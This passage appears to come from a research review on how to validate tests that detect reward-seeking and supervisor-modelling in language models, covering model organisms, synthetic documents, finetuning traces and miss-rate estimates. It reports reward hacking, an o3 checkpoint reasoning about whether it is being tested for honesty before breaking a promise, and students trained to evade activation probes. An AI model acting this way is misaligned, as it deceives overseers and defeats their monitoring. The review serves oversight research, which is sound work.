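They conclude that the prompt version can detect reward-seeking but can't compare checkpoints, partly because it didn't show the increase they expected from further reinforcement learning, while the version with synthetic documents did. But nobody knows the true order of the checkpoints, so the disagreement between the two versions doesn't establish which is right. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which could have reduced its gaps in the prompt version.

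A better check would use students whose order of loyalty is known, such as copies of the grader-pleasing organism saved at several points in its training. Researchers would first measure each copy's loyalty in new scenarios, then see which version of the test ranked the copies in the same order. They could also compare Redwood's reward hackers with their original models.

### Students that see through the documents

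Training on documents avoids an obvious conflict in the prompt, but a model could still work out that the documents were fake. Højmark and colleagues used other models to search about 80,000 responses for this suspicion and reviewed the most suspicious by hand. They found one response, from a reward hacker, that considered whether the information about the grader might be a "red herring", but the search could not detect doubts that a model left unstated.

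The late o3 checkpoint sometimes wondered about its situation. In one response that the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as failures and considered whether it was in a test of honesty. It decided that it wasn't, because the grader would run automatic tests on its code. It then made the promise and broke it. If it had decided that it was in an honesty test, it might have kept the promise to improve its score, and an observer would have seen only honest behaviour.

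In a discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work, one of the researchers said that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would detect that the false information didn't fit with what they had learned. The researcher also thought developers could probably train even current models to recognise implanted facts. Giving the grader-pleasing organism this training would make it a useful positive control. Researchers could confirm that it still pleased its grader, then see whether the test missed it.

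A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that a new model isn't reward-seeking. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the test worked reliably, and they acknowledge that a negative result could mean the recipe didn't suit the model. To rule this out, someone would have to build a reward-seeking student from the same model and show that the recipe detects it. The existing organisms don't rule it out for o3 because they come from a different model and were finetuned differently. The researchers trained a small set of added weights in the organisms, but all the weights in the o3 checkpoints.

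The test can also miss motives that the documents don't address. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that might want developers to deploy them, whatever reward they receive. Such a model might ignore the grader's preferences unless it thought they affected its deployment. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, a list of follow-up projects from the same research effort, notes that the results don't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It suggests changing what a model believes will happen if it pleases or displeases its graders.

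### Adapting the test to an intent experiment

In this study, the documents state what users or the leadership want, so a model that follows intent only has to remember that preference and act on it. In the sums example, the supervisor wants correct answers but can't give them for large sums, so the student has to work them out. The study doesn't test whether a model follows intent when the supervisor can't state the intended answer.

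An adapted test could tell both copies of a student that the supervisor wants correct totals, but give them different accounts of her mistakes. One copy would learn that she always makes the leading digit of a large sum one too high, and the other that she always makes it one too low. The experimenters would then ask each copy for 4,812 + 3,759. The table shows the answers to expect from four types of student, assuming they believe the documents.

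| Student | Copy told that her leading digit is too high | Copy told that her leading digit is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts her verdicts | 9,571 | 7,571 |
| Learned in training to make the digit one too high | 9,571 | 9,571 |
| Follows her intent | 8,571 | 8,571 |
| Can't add large numbers | Usually wrong, in no fixed way | Usually wrong, in no fixed way |

Only the student that predicts the grader's verdicts changes its answer to match the new belief. The student that learned an error rule still repeats the old mistake, but its gap is zero, like that of the student that follows intent. Experimenters would therefore need to score the answers as well as the gap, and to run the test on reference students of all four types.

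A gap between the two copies' answers could be informative even on items whose correct answer nobody knows, which would be a considerable advantage over tests that need an answer key. If the copies differ only in what they believe about the supervisor, and their answers differ to match, something besides the facts of the item is influencing them. Finding no gap would be much less informative, because a student could have learned the supervisor's errors as fixed rules, forgotten the documents or recognised the test.

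The two copies must differ only in their beliefs about the supervisor, which is difficult to arrange with hard questions. If the documents describe an expert who judges that a certain program is safe, a student that follows intent may take her opinion as evidence and change its own view. It would then look like a student that models her. For sums, experimenters can state in the documents that the leading digit is a mistake, but they can't do this for a question that nobody can answer. They could instead ask each copy the same question on behalf of someone unconnected with the supervisor. If the answers still differ, the documents have probably changed what the student believes about the subject.

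A second pair of copies could learn about the mistakes of someone who never sees the student's work, such as a neighbour. This control would be equivalent to the fictional EU law. If the student's totals followed the neighbour's mistakes as closely as the supervisor's, the documents would be influencing its arithmetic in general.

Experimenters could find selective students by varying the capacity that the documents give for the supervisor's calculator. A selective student would repeat the supervisor's mistake on a ten-digit sum if it believed her calculator handled eight digits, but not if it believed the calculator handled twelve. Experimenters would need to check that a student built to behave this way still does so after training on the documents.

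## Whether constructed students stand in for naturally trained ones

Researchers usually build a positive control quickly, by finetuning a model on one kind of example until it starts modelling its supervisor. The students that people worry about would pick up this habit in ordinary training, without anyone intending it. A test might therefore detect traces of the finetuning instead of the supervisor-modelling. Even if its measured miss rate on constructed students were close to zero, it could still miss a student that had learned to model its supervisors from feedback on thousands of different tasks.

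If researchers finetune one student on 20,000 large sums with the supervisor's labels and leave the intent-following student untouched, a test that reads activations could tell the two apart by detecting which one recently trained on a lot of arithmetic. The researchers can remove this difference by training the intent-following student on the same sums with correct labels. But only the first student has had to overwrite a skill it already had, and that may leave other signs the test could detect.

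The term "model organism" makes built students sound more representative than they are. The LessWrong post *on model organisms 1* points out that biologists find their model organisms in the wild. These animals share ancestors with the species they stand for. Biologists also engineer "knockouts", which lack one gene, to learn what that gene does. A built student is closer to an engineered mutant. It can show how a test responds to supervisor-modelling, but it isn't drawn from the students that ordinary training produces.

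A constructed student can differ from a naturally trained one in how it acquired the habit, how its network represents the habit, and how strongly it shows the habit. Narrow training can change all three at once, but each difference needs a different remedy.

### How the student acquired the habit

AI companies pretrain their models on the internet and then train them further on a diverse mixture of tasks. Cloud and Slocum (2025) explain in *narrow finetuning is different* that when the training data is narrow, the loss does not measure most of what the model does. The model's behaviour outside the training task can therefore become degenerate or strange. For example, a student trained only on sums gets no correction if its answers about history get worse.

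A constructed student may also learn something simpler than a naturally trained one would. In ordinary training, modelling a supervisor would have to help across many tasks and many people, which might give a student a general picture of what human raters believe. A student trained on one person's sums may learn only her leading digits.

Szablewski and colleagues tried to narrow this gap. Most of their models acquired a quirk through extra training at the end, but for some they changed an earlier stage instead. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers published all of its training data. The earlier stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers edited the data to be consistent with the quirk, for example by rewriting answers about food to favour Italian dishes, and then reran the stage.

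These "integrated" models were usually among the hardest to interpret. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk in an average of 10.8% of attempts on integrated models, compared with 41% across all the directly trained models. The Italian-food quirk was an exception, since another tool detected it fairly well in the integrated model.

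Szablewski and colleagues changed only one stage of training. They expect habits acquired even earlier to be harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. They also consider their models, which have about a billion parameters, too small for sophisticated behaviour. Such behaviour would probably include predicting a supervisor's verdicts on new kinds of item.

The acquisition gap matters more for some claims than for others. A reference student is a reasonable stand-in for the students in a weak-to-strong experiment, because both learn from a short round of finetuning on one supervisor's labels. It is a much poorer stand-in for a commercial model.

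### Traces of finetuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

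Here *h* is the activation at token *j* of text *i*, and *N* is the number of texts. The researchers translated this average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added a scaled version of it to the model's activations while the model wrote, which pushed the text towards the subject of the finetuning. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Adding the difference turned its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into something about cats and coffee.

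An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had been trained on. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject.

| What the agent could use | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The traces and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| The traces alone | 82% | 24% |
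| 50 prompts, no traces | 39% | 1% |

The traces revealed the subject of the training far more often than its details. In an intent experiment, the traces might therefore show that a student trained on sums, but not whether it models the person who labelled them.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the organisms' activations with the original models' activations. The organisms became worse at predicting their own finetuning data, and those built from two of the three base models became better at predicting ordinary text.

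Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. This strongly supports the objection, because such traces made the built organisms so easy to identify.

Traces can also appear in a model's answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, examined 18,584 responses from *AuditBench* models trained on synthetic documents. About 15% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had no connection to the prompt. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model named the fictional AI system.

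Readers disputed how much of the note's other evidence showed damage. The note also reports malformed reasoning, but one of the *AuditBench* researchers replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, and that their main results came from a different set of models. Another commenter argued that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions less well. Neither reply accounts for the leaked text, which would give an auditor a clue that wouldn't be present in a naturally trained model.

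### Damage to the rest of the model

Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for judging a model organism. It should show the intended behaviour only when triggered, keep the original model's general abilities, and have written reasoning and activations that resemble the original model's on unrelated prompts.

Of the 11 earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only one fully measured whether the reasoning looked natural, and only one other fully measured whether the activations did. The reviewers credit three of the projects, including Szablewski and colleagues' study, with measuring only the behaviour itself.

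To score reasoning, Wang and colleagues show a judge model some maths solutions by the organism and by the original model, and then ask which of the two wrote a new solution. The score is

$$2 \times (1 - \text{judge's accuracy})$$

with a maximum of 1, which means that the judge can only guess. The published car-buying organisms averaged 0.467, so the judge recognised them about 77% of the time. Retraining them with DPO instead of on example answers raised this score significantly, along with their general knowledge and the quality of their conversation.

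Damage to a model doesn't always make its quirk easier to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words layer by layer. They found more of the quirk in models that had stayed closer to the original. The amount they found had a correlation of 0.76 with exam scores and 0.61 with conversation quality.

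In Wang and colleagues' own medical models, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Among racially biased models, a related tool produced more words connected with the bias for those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among gender-biased models, it produced fewer such words for those with higher conversation quality (−0.40). The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that damage causes these differences, but the correlations undermine a common assumption behind the objection, that a built student must be easier to catch than a natural one.

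### How strongly the student shows the habit

Positive controls that model their supervisor at every opportunity cause spectrum bias, because a natural student might do so only occasionally. Szablewski and colleagues matched their models for strength by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all versions of a quirk were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The versions still differed greatly in readability, so strength alone can't explain those differences.

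They didn't vary the strength of any one quirk, however. Quirks that appeared more often were easier to find, but they were different quirks and may have been easier to find for other reasons. To measure the effect of strength, researchers would need versions of one supervisor-modelling student that repeat, say, 10%, 50% and 90% of the supervisor's errors.

Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match their training recipes for how strongly the models showed the trained behavior. Differences in that strength, rather than in the training method, may therefore explain part of the gap between the recipes that were easiest and hardest to audit.

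### Building students in several ways

One reply to the objection is to build the students with several different recipes, which estimating the miss rate reliably already requires. *Three types of model organism*, a post on what such models are for, argues that when independently constructed models behave the same way, a real system is more likely to behave that way too. Their agreement is weaker evidence if every recipe shares a shortcut, such as narrow finetuning at the end.

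Researchers should vary the training data and the underlying model as well as the training method. Szablewski and colleagues trained some models to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, then repeated the training with invented data instead of existing data. The new models showed the habit just as often but were generally harder to read. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable models.

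Adding distillation takes little extra work. Szablewski and colleagues trained a second model, from the other family, on answers written by a model with a quirk. The activation oracle's success depended on how the first model had learned the quirk.

| How the first model learned the quirk | Share of attempts in which the oracle found it in the second model |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | 28.9% |
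| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| DPO | 5.6% |

The researchers suggest that finetuning data is often written in an odd style, which leaves a signature in the first model. The second model is trained only on the first model's answers, which look much more ordinary.

Experimenters could distil a supervisor-modelling student in the same way, but they would have to check again that the result models the supervisor. Even if the original student predicts the supervisor's verdicts, the distilled one might learn only the pattern in her errors from the original's answers. That would make it a different type of student, and probably one that is easier to detect.

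### Mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data to the finetuning as possible without losing the intended habit. In their experiments, one unrelated text for every ten finetuning documents was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. All three base models also absorbed the intended false facts less well, one more so than the other two.

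Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results with equal amounts. In eight comparisons, mixing made the activation oracle substantially less accurate in two, made it more accurate in two, and left its accuracy about the same in four. They had matched their models for habit strength, which may explain part of the disagreement, because mixing can weaken a habit and make it harder to find. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because two of Minder and colleagues' base models lost most of their traces with only a small loss of the trained belief, and the two studies also used different tools.

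Mixing can add traces of its own. Wang and colleagues found that general chat data made the reasoning of their medical models look less natural in all six comparisons, by between 0.028 and 0.157 on the scale from 0 to 1. The models had picked up the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The medical models' activations had shown almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was little to remove. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it.

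Mixing in other data also makes an intent experiment more like ordinary training, where one supervisor's sums would be a tiny part of the data. The added data must not contain correct answers to the large sums, or it will weaken the supervisor-modelling that the control is supposed to have.

### Students that the testers didn't help to build

Testers who know a recipe can fit their test to it without meaning to. One way to avoid this is to use reward hackers from another organisation, as Højmark and colleagues did. Another is to leave out one recipe at a time. With six recipes, the testers would adjust the test using students from five, measure the miss rate on the sixth, and repeat until each recipe had been left out once.

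Suppose the test misses 5% of students from the recipes used to adjust it and 40% of students from the recipe left out. Then 40% is the better estimate of how often it will miss naturally trained students. The true rate may be even higher, because ordinary training probably differs more from each of the six recipes than they differ from one another.

Such procedures may not be enough. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They find several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. *Did you lie?* likewise treats contests between a team that builds lying models and a team that detects them as a substitute for real examples, which don't yet exist for highly capable misaligned models.

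Supervisor-modelling is somewhat easier to label, at least on arithmetic problems, where the correct answers can be computed. Experimenters could run ordinary weak-to-strong training hundreds of times, keep the students that repeat the supervisor's exact errors on these problems, and use them as controls for a test that reads activations. These students would have learned to imitate the supervisor without being built to do so. However, the sample would still leave out students that imitate only where nobody can check.

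### Controls of graded difficulty

Researchers can try to build controls that are harder to catch than natural students, instead of matching them. *Three types of model organism* calls these "worst-case" organisms. If a test catches a student that is harder to detect than any natural one, it should catch the natural ones too. A commenter objected to relying on the hope that a control is harder to catch, and the author replied that researchers need good reasons to believe it is.

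*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues) gives a rough scale of how hard models are to audit. Its investigator had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and less success with models trained more strongly not to confess. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a useful model organism is one that fails where its overseer would fail and still has the knowledge it withholds.

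A difficulty scale made for one test may not suit another. In Szablewski and colleagues' results, the order of the training methods changed with the quirk and the tool, so a hard control for the activation oracle could be an easy one for the logit lens. Researchers therefore need to judge a control's difficulty by how their own test works. If the test compares the student's answers with the supervisor's errors, they could make the control harder by reducing the share of those errors that the student repeats. If the test uses a probe, they could train the student to lower the probe's score while keeping its behaviour the same. The lying organisms in *Did you lie?* were not trained against a probe in this way, and the paper describes such training as an important next step.

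### Why a miss counts for more than a catch

If constructed controls are easier to catch than naturally trained students, a test will miss the natural students at least as often as it misses the controls. A 60% miss rate on easy controls is therefore a lower bound on the miss rate for natural students, and passing such a test is weak evidence at best that a student follows intent.

Catching easy controls sets no useful upper bound. Suppose a share *s* of natural supervisor-modelling students resemble the controls closely enough for the test to treat them alike, and suppose the test misses all the others. If *m* is the miss rate on the controls, the miss rate on natural students is

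$$m_{\text{natural}} = s\,m + (1 - s)$$

The table shows the consequences for a test that misses only 5% of its controls and has a 5% false alarm rate, assuming even prior odds.

| Natural supervisor-modelling students that resemble the controls | Miss rate on natural students | Chance of supervisor-modelling after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 10% | 9% |
| 80% | 24% | 20% |
| 50% | 53% | 36% |
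| 0% | 100% | 51% |

More controls from the same recipes would hardly change these figures. Even if the test never missed a control, the chance would be 17% if 80% of natural students resembled the controls. The table is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the test catches none of the students that don't resemble its controls. A test would probably catch some of them, but the blind test gives no estimate of how many.

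Missing the control discredits a test only if the control was easier for that test to catch than a naturally trained model. For example, an auditor who relies on explanations would fail with the car-buying model, which gave none, but might succeed with a naturally trained model that could still explain itself. Researchers should check the control for such damage and record why they expect it to be easy to catch before they see the result. Otherwise they can excuse any miss by calling the control unrealistic.

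The value of *s* also depends on the kind of test. A test that counts the supervisor's exact errors on items with computed answers will detect any student that repeats enough of them, however it learned to. It can miss a natural student that imitates the supervisor only if the imitation is confined to items the test leaves out. A test that reads activations also requires the natural student's network to represent the habit much as the controls' networks do. That assumption is far stronger, given how much readability varied between models that differed only in how Szablewski and colleagues had trained them.
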